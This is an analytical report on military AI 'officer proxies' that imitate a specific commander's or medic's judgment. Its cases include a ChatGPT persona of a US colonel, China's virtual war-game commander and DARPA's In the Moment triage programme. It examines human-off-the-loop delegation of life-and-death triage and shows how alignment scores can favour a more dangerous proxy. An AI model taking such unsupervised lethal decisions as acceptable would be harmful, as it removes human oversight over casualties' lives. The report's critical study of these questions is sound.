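# Command responsibility when an AI system copies a particular officer's judgment

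## What an officer proxy is and what has been built so far

An officer proxy is an AI system tuned to make or recommend decisions as one particular officer or medic would. The person whose judgment it copies is called the modelled officer. Armed forces have tried versions of the idea in simulations since about 2001. Since 2022 the United States has funded research into such systems that could one day decide without a human checking. In 2025 a US Army regiment used a chatbot that imitated its colonel to help plan an exercise.

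Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can face criminal punishment for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. Courts developed the doctrine for human subordinates, and none appears to have ruled on harm that resulted from a machine imitating the superior.

An officer proxy takes its preferences from a particular officer, whereas most military decision aids take theirs from something impersonal, such as doctrine or expert consensus. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on one such aid in the 101st Airborne Division, where a brigade under Col. Ryan Bell trained large language models on joint, Army and division doctrine and gave each staff section its own bot. Bell also found areas where the brigade did not want to use AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a medical counterpart called *AI for Combat Care*, an effort to build tools that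 assess casualties and recommend treatment at the point of injury. If Bell handed the brigade to a successor, the doctrine bots could go on as before, but a proxy of Bell would immediately be out of date.

*ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for adapting language models to personal values, includes a test case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more severely. The untuned model treats the thief first because of the severity of the wounds. When prompted to care a great deal about moral desert, the same model treats the other patient first, citing that person's greater moral merit. The medical facts are the same in both runs, and only a decision-maker attribute has changed, meaning a measured tendency that separates one competent decision-maker from another. (DARPA's term is "key decision-maker attribute", or KDMA.) A proxy is a system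 whose attributes are set to match a particular person's, including, unless someone intervenes, any that are undesirable under the law.

An officer proxy copies a particular officer, but the "human digital twins" in *Compound AI for Decision Advantage* (Volkova, Cassani and colleagues, 2025) are not based on real people. They were built for a simulated search and rescue mission: a medical specialist, a combat engineer and an evacuation transporter. The software drew their personality scores from a statistical distribution, and a language model wrote biographies to fit. The twins therefore can't be compared with an original, and no real person's reputation depends on what they do.

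A proxy is also different from an autonomous weapon, though the two can overlap. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as a system that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition does not depend on whose judgment the system follows. A proxy may do work that involves no weapon, such as drafting a paragraph of a plan or picking which casualty flies out first, but a proxy connected to a missile battery is also an autonomous weapon.

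DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the call for proposals that opened its main research programme on such systems, draws a related contrast with self-driving cars. A car's engineers fix its attitude to risk in advance, without consulting the people who will ride in it, and the driver cannot independently find out how closely that attitude matches their own. DARPA thought this might be reasonable on roads, where the rules hardly change from day to day, but judged it unsuitable for military operations, where rules of engagement and the commander's intent vary with the situation.

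### Three levels of use

The same proxy can do three different jobs. At the lowest level, it predicts what the officer would say. For example, a captain with a half-finished plan can ask it what the colonel is likely to dislike and fix that before taking the plan to the colonel. At the next level, it recommends a choice, which a human with the authority to decide accepts or rejects. At the highest level, it makes the decision itself, such as which casualty goes onto the helicopter, and the decision takes effect without anyone reviewing it first.

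Military writers usually describe this in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts while someone who can step in watches. At the third level, with the human off the loop, it acts without approval or anyone watching who can step in.

The deploying commander, not the software, sets the level. This is the commander who puts the proxy to use, and may or may not be the modelled officer. The levels are harder to keep apart in a working headquarters than on paper. A recommendation is close to a decision if tired people always accept it, and so is a prediction if forty staff officers start work because of it.

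### Proxies that advise a staff

The early attempts were laborious. Vakas, Prince and colleagues (2001), in *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS*, described an addition to a US war simulation. One module assessed the situation and selected a course of action according to doctrine, and a second biased that selection to reflect a commander's leadership style.

Sixteen years later, Russell, Santos and colleagues (2017), in *Capturing a Commander's decision making style*, tried to learn a naval commander's style from behaviour in an online warfare game. They modelled the commander's focus and beliefs at each stage of a decision and recorded which action led to the next stage. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain a person's actions. Using those goals, the model could recommend an action the commander might have taken when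 faced with a new problem. In this report's terms, it was a second-level proxy, and it needed a record of past play and a purpose-built model of the mind.

Chatbots removed most of that work. In *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, Major Mike Eads (2025) describes making a proxy of Colonel Donald R. Neal Jr. in about eight hours. Eads was serving under Neal as executive officer of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, a US Army unit based in Germany. He called the proxy D6.1, after Neal's callsign, Dragoon 6. He made it in ChatGPT, partly by having the chatbot interview him about Neal and partly from Neal's written guidance, and says it entered service on 19 February 2025.

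D6.1 was tested in a command post exercise, in which a headquarters practises planning and control without moving all its troops. It analysed the higher headquarters' mission, gave feedback on staff work, and wrote a problem statement, a mission statement, and initial and updated planning guidance. In under 30 seconds it produced the criteria by which the staff would compare possible courses of action. D6.1 was meant to speed up planning. Eads preferred a plan that was 70 per cent right in three hours to one that was 90 per cent right in six to twelve, because an enemy armoured formation can cover a lot of ground in the extra time.

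Eads reports that the regiment cut its planning cycle nearly in half and briefing preparation by 50 per cent. Only part of this improvement was due to D6.1. In the same exercise, the staff also gave up PowerPoint, planned directly in the Army's Maven Smart System and had its sections work in parallel instead of waiting for one another as before. Eads himself attributes the shorter planning cycle to the parallel work. He does not report how often D6.1's guidance matched what Neal would have said. Eads, who built the persona, refined it on real staff work until it seemed to him to mirror the colonel better.

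Eads warns against over-reliance. Staff who do not check the output may let faulty assumptions or irrelevant facts into a plan, so he calls for disciplined review and auditing, and describes what the AI produces as a starting point and "not an end product". That places D6.1 at the first two levels, where Eads probably means it to stay. But in the Army's planning process the commander gives planning guidance, and the staff waits for it because everything afterwards depends on it. D6.1 supplied a prediction of that guidance so that the staff would not have to wait. Neal would still have chosen among the courses of action, but the staff would have developed them under the predicted guidance and compared them by criteria he had perhaps not written.

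Eads proposes going further, with a shared version to which every staff section contributes. In fast-moving situations, he would have the persona recommend courses of action before anyone has briefed the commander. He also suggests making personas of enemy commanders from their speeches and wartime decisions, for the staff to plan against. *Commander, Don't Give Up Your Voice* (From the Green Notebook, 2026) takes up the general idea, urging staffs to maintain "living personas" of their senior leaders, mostly so that documents written with AI sound like the leader. It also tells leaders to take ownership of these personas, but it is discussing prose style rather than legal responsibility.

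### Full authority, inside a war game

Chinese researchers have reached the third level in computer war games, where nobody can get hurt. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) describes a "virtual commander" that simulates the thinking and behaviour of a human one so that a game can run with no person in the loop. The simulated units could fight, but the software could not command them competently at the level of a joint campaign, so the games needed human commanders, who are scarce.

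The project became public in May 2024. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the system had supreme command in large-scale war games involving every branch of the People's Liberation Army. Its makers confined it to a laboratory at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, according to Chen. Outside the laboratory, only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the armed forces, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun".

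Two features make it more than a strong game-playing program. The first is its adjustable personality. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* describes the default as a calm and experienced strategist who recalls similar situations from memory and quickly devises a workable plan. Researchers can shift it towards the style of a particular general: Peng Dehuai, who took risks and struck fast in the Korean War, or Lin Biao, who avoided risk and planned meticulously. The second is a deliberate limit on its store of decision-making knowledge. When the store is full, the system loses some of that knowledge, in imitation of human forgetting. This limit makes more sense if the aim is to simulate a human commander realistically than if it is only to win.

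It is debatable whether this counts as an officer proxy. Peng and Lin both died in the 1970s, so neither can correct the copy, disown it or stand trial for it. China's official position is also that, in real operations, machines may sort data and draft options, but the human commander keeps final authority and the responsibility attached to it. War on the Rocks reported in August 2026 that the army's newspaper repeatedly gives this assurance.

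### In the Moment

In the Moment, a US medical programme that DARPA announced in March 2022, comes closest to a proxy with real authority. It deals with decisions that have no agreed right answer, on which two seasoned leaders facing the same scenario may differ, according to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The programme's example is triage, deciding the order in which to treat casualties when not all can be treated at once. Because engineers can't test such a system against correct answers, as they normally would, DARPA proposed to test how closely its choices resemble those of people whom others already trust.

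*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a human's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Delegating means giving another person or system the authority to decide while staying answerable. DARPA hypothesizes that people will delegate more readily to a system that shares their priorities.

The original plan had two phases. In the first 24 months, contractors would align an algorithm with a group of trusted people on triage in small units far from help. In the next 18 months, they would move to mass-casualty events and fine-tune the algorithm to one individual. DARPA named the contractors in June 2023. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the companies building the algorithms, says the second phase began in April 2025 and has included cybersecurity as well as medicine. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*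 describes trials in October 2025 for which British defence scientists borrowed the method. Medics judged whether they would delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

DARPA's target was for triage professionals to prefer the aligned algorithm over an unaligned one 60 per cent of the time in the first phase and 85 per cent in the second. The evaluators, McVay, de Visser and colleagues, have since reported 85 per cent in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. That is a much larger claim, which a measure of preference between two algorithms cannot support.

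DARPA's programme set out to make the third level, "human-off-the-loop delegation", possible. Kitware gives this as the second phase's aim, and the 2022 call had already excluded any approach that needed a human in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions, whether in the programme's tests or in operational use. Later descriptions leave more room for human judgment. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), programme manager Matt Turek expected the work to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that humans could override, and Kitware wrote in 2026 of supporting human judgment "rather than overriding it". These descriptions can all be true of one technology, because the deploying commander picks the level.

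The call also gives the example of a fully autonomous triage system fine-tuned to the senior leader of a combat support hospital, such as a colonel who is a trained trauma surgeon. Because of the colonel's position, authority and training, DARPA expects that others would probably hold the colonel responsible for every decision in the hospital, including the machine's. It concludes that the system must match the colonel very closely, or the colonel will not dare to let it run unsupervised. The argument rests on an assumption about responsibility for which DARPA offers no legal authority. No one has built this hospital system under the programme, because the call ruled out proposals to implement its examples directly.

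### Who may have to answer, and how

In DARPA's example, the colonel is both the modelled officer and the deploying commander. In real units these would often be different people, because officers change posts every few years and a hospital that has come to rely on a good proxy may keep it when the original officer leaves. The successor who switches it on is then the deploying commander of a proxy for someone else's judgment. The successor's superior may have approved the system or failed to ask about it. The user, perhaps a medic, reads the output and acts on it. The developer may be a defence contractor or a general AI company. In the case of D6.1, a major developed the proxy with a ChatGPT account, and the company behind the chatbot did not know who Colonel Neal was. The last party is the state whose forces they all serve.

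These people and bodies can face different kinds of liability. Criminal liability means that a prosecutor can bring a person to trial and a court can send that person to prison. The prosecution generally has to prove both the act or failure to act and a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. Command responsibility is a form of criminal liability. Civil liability means having to pay for damage. The injured person or the family normally brings the claim, and the defendant can be a company, a hospital or a government. Carelessness is often enough, and the standard of proof is lower.

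Each military service handles its own discipline. An officer who neglects a duty can lose a command, rank or pay even if no one has committed a war crime or sued. More serious breaches go to courts-martial, which can impose criminal punishment. Under international law, a state can owe reparation to another state even if no individual is guilty of anything. One death can give rise to several of these kinds of liability, and a person who avoids one may still face another.

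The list leaves out the machine because a court can neither jail D6.1 nor make it pay. A person or institution has to answer for what a proxy does, or nobody will, and copying an officer's judgment makes it harder to say who. Suppose the colonel is asleep when the proxy sends one casualty to surgery ahead of another, who dies. The colonel did not make that choice or know there was one to make, but engineers tuned the system on the colonel's own answers so that it would choose as the colonel does. If the proxy chose as the colonel would have, "the computer decided" sounds like a weak excuse. If it chose differently, the colonel can fairly object that this was never their judgment, although everyone in the hospital treated it as such. It is also unclear whose decision it is if the colonel has left for another post and a successor switched the system on.

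## How an officer's judgment is measured and copied

Whether a proxy made the choice the colonel would have made depends on how well engineers measured the colonel's judgment. Major Eads relied on his own impression of whether the persona resembled his colonel. In the Moment's researchers instead pick the attributes on which competent people differ, put short test scenarios to the officer and turn the answers into a probability distribution. They then tune an AI system towards that distribution and calculate how closely it matches, though each step loses some information about the officer's judgment.

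### Attributes and probes

The attributes in DARPA's 2022 call can concern either the outcomes a person prefers or how the person decides. Examples include appetite for risk and whether someone keeps looking for the best option or takes the first that is good enough.

For triage, researchers have used narrower attributes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on two. A medic high on "volume of life" will treat several moderately injured patients before one severely wounded patient if that saves more people. A medic high on "quality of life" favours patients who are likely to function well afterwards, for instance by returning to duty.

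Nobody has settled which attributes belong on the list. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), an early paper from the programme, took its attributes, including risk aversion, fairness and sticking to protocol, from published research and interviews with triage experts. Cohn and colleagues began with willingness to deny care, quality of life and the success of the mission. The programme's evaluators, McVay and colleagues, used four others: how far a medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened, favours patients from the medic's own unit, protects their own safety, and looks for more casualties instead of staying with the present ones. DARPA wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), for companies bidding to help, that it still needed "to understand what to align to". If a proxy is tuned on four attributes and the officer's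 decisions also depend on a fifth, the proxy will handle the fifth according to the language model's own tendencies.

A probe is a short test scenario, usually with fixed choices, designed to measure one attribute. In a typical probe from Cohn and colleagues, a combat medic faces two casualties, and the participant must pick one of five courses of action. Participants completed a series of these probes on a computer, under time pressure and with incomplete information. Each answer is scored by the numerical value its course of action has on the attribute. In the first study, subject matter experts assigned these values.

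This measures only one part of judgment. Cohn and colleagues divide a decision into taking in the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out, and they designed their triage probes to test the planning. A surgeon's greatest strength may be noticing that a quiet casualty is the one in trouble, or thinking of a course of action that isn't among the listed options. Because the probe supplies both the situation and the options, a proxy could match the surgeon's answers perfectly without having either ability.

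The method also assumes that attributes are stable. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who first treats the patients with the best odds and then, once enough of them are safe, turns to the most critical. They read this as one constant preference that leads to different choices as circumstances change. That reading is plausible, but it makes the assumption hard to refute, since nearly any inconsistency could be explained the same way. They leave the study of how profiles change over time to future work.

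Some evidence suggests that the answers predict behaviour. McVay and colleagues also put people through a less constrained triage exercise in virtual reality, and found that the earlier assessments predicted the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. Virtual reality is still quite different from a real mass-casualty event, but it is a better test than another questionnaire.

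### From answers to a distribution

Suppose one medic answers six probes on volume of life and scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, while a second scores 0.8 every time. Both average 0.8, but the second is far more predictable, and a system that copied only the average would treat the two medics identically. Cohn and colleagues therefore represent each attribute as a probability distribution, which records how much a person's choices vary as well as their average.

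To get a smooth distribution from a few answers they use kernel density estimation. The method places a small hump, normally a bell curve, over each answer and averages the humps:

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here n is the number of answers, xᵢ is the score of the i-th answer, K is the shape of the hump and h is its width. A very small h makes the medic's profile a row of spikes, while a very large h makes it one broad hill that would fit almost anybody. The choice of h can matter a lot with six answers, but it matters less with hundreds.

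The team had a practical reason for preferring distributions. In a small internal trial, single-number targets kept alignment scores between about 0.3 and 0.5, on a scale with a maximum of 1, even for systems whose decisions the researchers had deliberately crafted to match. Distributions spread the scores out, which makes it easier to look for a relationship with trust but doesn't prove that the scores are right. Because the scores depend on how the tester represented the target, an alignment score of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing which representation was used.

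A bigger difficulty is the number of probes. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per decision-maker per scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one experiment and six in the next. Smoothing six answers into a continuous curve can't recover a tendency that never appeared in them. If an officer picks a certain option one time in ten, the chance that it never comes up in six independent probes is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. With 12 probes the chance is still 28 per cent, and with 50 it falls to about half of one per cent. A short test is therefore quite likely to miss an officer's unusual choices, which may be the ones that matter in a later inquiry.

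### Three ways to tune the system

The simplest method is prompting. Without retraining the language model, engineers add a description of the target to the instructions it reads before each case, for example that the decision-maker cares a great deal about following protocol. *ALIGN*, the software with the test case about the injured thief, reports this method's accuracy on triage scenarios. An untuned model was correct about 50 per cent of the time, as one would expect if it made the same choice whether the target was high or low on an attribute. With prompts, four models averaged between 66 and 75 per cent. Despite these averages, prompting failed on some attributes. One small model reached 75 per cent on moral desert but stayed at 50 per cent on risk aversion, so telling it to be cautious or bold made no measurable difference.

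These were open models from 2024, and current ones may well do better. But the test was easier than copying an officer, because the target was either "high" or "low". A real colonel is likely to be somewhere in between on most attributes.

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed few-shot comparative regression, a method in which a language model rates the options and separate software chooses among them. The model receives a definition of one attribute, five similar scenarios that already have scores, and the new scenario with all its options. It writes out its reasoning, then rates the options together on that attribute. It repeats this process for each of the other attributes. In the more accurate version, the software repeats the ratings five times and averages them. The software then calculates which option's ratings are nearest to the target and picks that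 option.

For example, suppose an officer's target is 0.9 for saving the most lives and 0.2 for favouring patients who were not to blame. The model rates option A at 0.6 and 0.1, and option B at 0.9 and 0.7. The distance from the target to A is √(0.3² + 0.1²), about 0.32. The distance to B is √(0² + 0.5²), or 0.5. The proxy picks A because the formula gives both attributes the same weight, even though B matches the officer exactly on saving lives. If the officer thinks saving lives matters much more, someone has to measure that preference too. Adams and colleagues leave weighting for future work.

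Their method has an advantage over prompting. Developers train general-purpose models to favour answers that look caring and fair, and Adams and colleagues found that prompted models performed poorly when the target was low on such qualities. A model prompted to imitate an officer who gives fairness little weight may well remain fairer than the officer. Choosing by distance reduces that bias and makes the copy more faithful, but it also removes a restraint that some commanders would have wanted to keep.

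The gains so far are modest. Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from Reddit and on people's ratings of chatbot answers. On a sample of targets, it picked the right answer 58 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 57 per cent for prompting. A much larger model raised accuracy on the chatbot ratings from 59 to 68 per cent but barely improved it on the moral questions. The method is slower than prompting, but the software can store the ratings and reuse them for a different target. A hospital that changed colonels could then retune its proxy by replacing a short row of numbers.

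Case-based retrieval works from precedent. Cohn and colleagues describe a system that stores earlier triage decisions along with the clinical facts and the profile of whoever made them. When a new casualty arrives, the system looks for medically similar cases decided by someone with the right profile and adapts those decisions. It also simulates how the patient's condition might change. An investigator could presumably ask to see the precedent, which is useful. The weakness is that a sufficiently unusual case has no close precedent, and unusual cases are common in war.

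### Scoring the match

Cohn and colleagues compare the person's distribution with the system's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure from information theory. Call the officer's distribution P and the proxy's Q, and let M be the average of the two. Then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)], added up over all the options x, and D(Q‖M) is the same with Q in place of P. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap at all.

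Suppose that over many probes an officer picks options A, B and C in shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the proxy picks them in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average M is 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. Option B contributes nothing, because the shares are equal, which leaves:

D(P‖M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.55) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.15) ≈ 0.075 − 0.058 = 0.017

D(Q‖M) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.55) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.15) ≈ −0.069 + 0.083 = 0.014

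Averaging the two gives a divergence of about 0.016 bits. DARPA wanted alignment scores that run from 0 for no alignment to 1 for full alignment. Subtracting the divergence from 1 is one simple way to produce such a score, and here it gives 0.984. The score is close to 1 even though the proxy picks C twice as often as the officer does. If C means leaving a treatable casualty to die, the proxy does so 200 times in a thousand such decisions and the officer 100 times.

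It gets worse if a second proxy never picks C at all.

| | A | B | C | Divergence from the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 bits |
| Proxy that picks C twice as often | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.016 bits |
| Proxy that never picks C | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.052 bits |

The second proxy's divergence is more than three times as large, so anyone choosing by alignment score would pick the first, which is more dangerous. The formula correctly measures how different two distributions are, but it doesn't account for which options kill people.

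A proxy can score perfectly and still disagree with the officer about individual casualties, because the score compares overall patterns of choices rather than decisions in the same case. If the officer picks C for ten casualties out of a hundred and the proxy picks C for ten different casualties, the divergence is zero, even if only the officer had good reason for those choices. A commander who wanted to rely on a score would therefore also need to know, at a minimum, how often the proxy and the officer agree case by case and how often the proxy makes each of the serious errors.

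### Whether likeness leads people to delegate

Cohn and colleagues tested DARPA's hypothesis about likeness and delegation in stages, and the results were mixed.

The team's first study had ten participants, some medical professionals and some laypeople, and tested only whether attributes could distinguish one person from another. The answers fell into clusters, which the team took as a sign of distinct styles. With only ten people, the study shows little more than that the method was worth pursuing.

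The next experiment had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. They reviewed decisions by anonymous decision-makers, without knowing that some were AI systems, and rated how much they trusted each one and whether they would delegate to it. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either volume of life or quality of life. Cohn and colleagues attributed this result to the small number of probes, AI systems trained on too narrow a range of situations, and scenarios that did not make the stakes clear to participants.

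For the third study, the team cut each scenario to six probes, added a standard estimate of injury severity, tried a new way of building distributions from little data, and showed participants the options each decision-maker had rejected. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. Because the team made all these changes at once, it is hard to know which helped.

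The researchers then changed how they scored the attributes. A separate group answered both simple trade-off questions and the realistic probes, and the researchers used those answers to work out how likely a person at each level of an attribute was to pick each option. They could then infer a new participant's level from that person's answers. When they reanalyzed the third study this way, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

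The new scoring is arguably better in principle, since it depends less on an expert's opinion of what each answer means. But the team developed it after seeing that quality of life had performed badly, and then applied it to the same data, which makes a chance finding more likely. The result needs to be tested on a new group of participants before anyone relies on it much. The scoring also makes an officer's profile depend partly on how other people answered, which could mislead if the officer is unlike them.

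*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical training, most of them recruited through Reddit. Each participant made a triage choice, then saw a fictional decision-maker face a similar case and make the same choice or the opposite one. Unsurprisingly, agreement raised trust, making the odds of a higher trust rating 1.87 times as great. The decision-maker was scripted rather than a tuned AI, and participants rated their trust without having to delegate anything. Smith and colleagues also suggest that explanations help most when the person already agrees with the system, but they found no significant interaction between explanations and agreement in their regression.

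The strongest evidence comes from McVay and colleagues, who studied 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. They showed each participant decisions from an AI system tuned to a target profile that resembled the participant, a system tuned to a profile that did not, and an untuned system. Alignment correlated with trust at about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings. The 85 per cent preference for the aligned system over the untuned one comes from the same participants, who had to choose one of the two. DARPA's first-phase target of 60 per cent was not demanding, since random choice would produce 50 per cent.

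These two results are consistent if likeness affects people's trust in a system only slightly, but enough to decide which of two systems they choose. Because the medics had to choose one, the result doesn't show how many would have preferred to delegate to neither.

Other work supports the same conclusion but adds little independent evidence. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) presented a validation of the approach at an engineering conference in May, but Summerville is also one of the evaluators who worked with McVay. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article published that October, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Cohn's and Smith's teams overlap heavily, and both had DARPA funding. Replication by an outside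 team would be worth more than another study by the same people.

The British trial of October 2025 could have some of that value, despite its borrowed methods. It took place at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire, and ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces, names 16 Medical Regiment as taking part. According to Dstl, the researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure each medic on four attributes: merit, quality of life, number of lives, and preference for casualties from a similar military background. Each medic could then delegate to an AI "medic" whose attributes either matched their own or did not. Dstl's March 2026 account describes the design but gives no results.

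Dstl and Cohn's team both concealed the AI, which is good experimental practice for isolating the effect of likeness. It is less helpful for predicting what happens in a hospital where everyone knows that the proxy is a machine. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people were averse to machines making life-and-death decisions and another in which people delegated more readily to AI than to a human, so it is unclear whether knowing this would make people more or less willing to delegate.

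In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues gave people the option that McVay's participants lacked. They had 121 people in the United States and Britain fill in a questionnaire about their values and then compare three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. One adviser recommended the choice that fit the participant's values, for reasons drawn from those values. Another made the same recommendation for reasons the participant cared less about. A third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite.

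When choosing whom to ask for advice, people picked the third adviser most often, in 40 per cent of cases, apparently because they liked hearing a challenge in terms they accepted. Later, when they considered using the advisers on new tasks, they refused all three in 12 per cent of cases if they would only consult the adviser, 27 per cent if it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 per cent if it would act for them. Among those who would let an adviser act, no type was reliably more popular than the others. The tasks were hypothetical and nobody's life was at risk, so the percentages would probably differ for medics. Still, a person can welcome advice from a system that shares their values without wanting it to act for them.

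These experiments are also hard to apply to an officer proxy because they test whether people trust a system that resembles themselves. A proxy of a colonel resembles the colonel, but its regular users are medics, nurses and eventually the colonel's successor. If likeness produces trust, a medic who disagrees with the colonel about priorities should trust the proxy less than a system tuned to the medic. But the medic may trust it more out of respect for the colonel. Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners. That depends on trust based on respect for the person copied, which the experiments so far were not designed to measure.

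### From trust to fitness

Even if the hypothesis is right and people delegate to systems that decide as they do, that would not show that the systems are fit to decide. DARPA's framework uses the alignment score as a proxy for *perceived* risk, and the actual risk can be much larger.

Doctors sometimes trust AI answers that are wrong. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares physicians' reliance on AI answers with whether the answers were correct. For the better of two systems, it reports over-reliance, meaning trust in a wrong answer, at 23.9 per cent. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for a triage proxy, because In the Moment's triage decisions, unlike the questions in that study, have no right answers. It is therefore hard to tell when trust in a proxy is misplaced.

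Likeness also does little to expose a proxy's errors, because people tend not to notice errors they share. If the hypothesis holds, a medic who favours casualties from their own unit will put more trust in a proxy that does the same. (Whether the law allows anyone to copy that preference is a separate question.) Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that a system built around a strong concern for quality of life could give severely disabled patients lower priority, and they want doctrine and ethics to limit personal tuning.

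*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats the question of how much likeness is enough as a problem in decision theory. A principal, the person with the decision to make, can keep it or delegate it to an agent. Whether delegation is rational depends on how closely the agent's goals match the principal's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and the agent's reach, meaning the range of problems and actions open to it.

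They first ask what it would take for a principal to hand over *any* decision to an agent. If the two have the same goals, the principal needs what they call total trust. This means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal must also expect it to be at least t, for every quantity and every value of t. If their goals may differ, the requirement is stricter. Given some technical assumptions, the principal must come to agree with the agent's preferences between actions after learning what the agent believes and wants. In practice that means near-perfect alignment, which no proxy tuned on four attributes and a dozen probes could reach.

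Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less, and here an imperfect copy can be worth having. One of their examples involves a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 dollars with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. On average opening it earns her 2 dollars, so she always opens it. Bob knows more, because he has seen one of the values that is *not* in the box. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, she should let him decide, and she would earn about 2.33 dollars on average. But Bob's payoffs differ from hers. Half the time he gets 4 more than she does from opening the box, and half the time 3 less. He then opens some boxes that he should leave shut and leaves some shut that he should open. Alice's average falls to about 1.92 dollars, and she does slightly better by deciding for herself. (Herrmann and colleagues reach the same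 verdict by a wider margin, because their total omits two of Bob's correct choices.)

Bob would be worth using despite the misalignment if he had better information or the difference in goals were smaller. A proxy can also be useful because it reaches more people. A surgeon can assess one casualty at a time, while software might assess fifty, so a proxy that differs somewhat from the surgeon could still save people the surgeon would never have reached. But greater reach can also do harm, for instance if a unit with no surgeon starts attempting cases it would otherwise have evacuated.

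An alignment score informs at most one of the three factors. Two proxies with the same score may differ completely in whether they recognise internal bleeding. Even as a measure of alignment, the score is narrower than what a health service or an army needs, because it measures only how closely the proxy matches the colonel. That match is what counts if the colonel is the principal. But when the colonel is an agent of the army, he or she may have preferences that the army does not share, and an exact copy reproduces them in every ward where the proxy runs.

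Herrmann and colleagues offer a measure that accounts for the dangerous option C. Their score weights each mistake by how bad it is for the principal, so one fatal error can outweigh many trivial disagreements. Using it for triage would mean putting numbers on deaths and disabilities and estimating which cases the proxy will face. People will disagree about the numbers, but a commander who deploys a proxy on its alignment score alone is also making a judgment about how much different mistakes matter, because that score gives a disagreement over a sprained ankle the same weight as one over a severed artery.

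They also consider letting the principal learn by experience, sometimes delegating and sometimes not, and keeping whichever works better. In early simulations, this approach settled on the best policy. They caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A staff officer can compare forty draft plans from a proxy with forty of the colonel's own and lose only time, but a hospital commander making the same comparison with real casualties would learn which was better partly from how many patients died.

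## Getting the officer's consent

An officer's consent to answer triage probes for a research team doesn't cover letting a hospital run on the results after the officer has moved to another post, so someone would have to ask for that separately. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate permissions for collecting a person's data, modelling how they think, running simulations on the model, letting it act for them, sharing it and putting it to any further use. This is meant to prevent "consent laundering", in which agreement to one step passes for agreement to the next. An officer would also need to know what happens to the copy when they leave, retire or die, and whether anyone will blame them for its mistakes.

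### How D6.1 got its material

Besides ChatGPT's interviews with Major Eads, D6.1 drew on documents about Colonel Neal's command philosophy, approach to mentorship and expectations of his staff. One document included a snapshot of Neal's Myers-Briggs assessment, which typed him as ISFJ (introverted, sensing, feeling, judging), with notes on what that meant for working with him. Eads does not describe Neal agreeing to any of this.

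Neal may well have known about the persona. The regiment used D6.1 in an exercise while he was in command, and Eads published an article with Neal's name in it. But a commander who knows about a persona and doesn't object hasn't necessarily agreed to everything the staff might do with it. The personality notes presumably existed to help people work with Neal, and drafting his planning guidance is a new purpose for them. The interviews are further removed from him, since they record a subordinate's opinion of him, which he may never have read.

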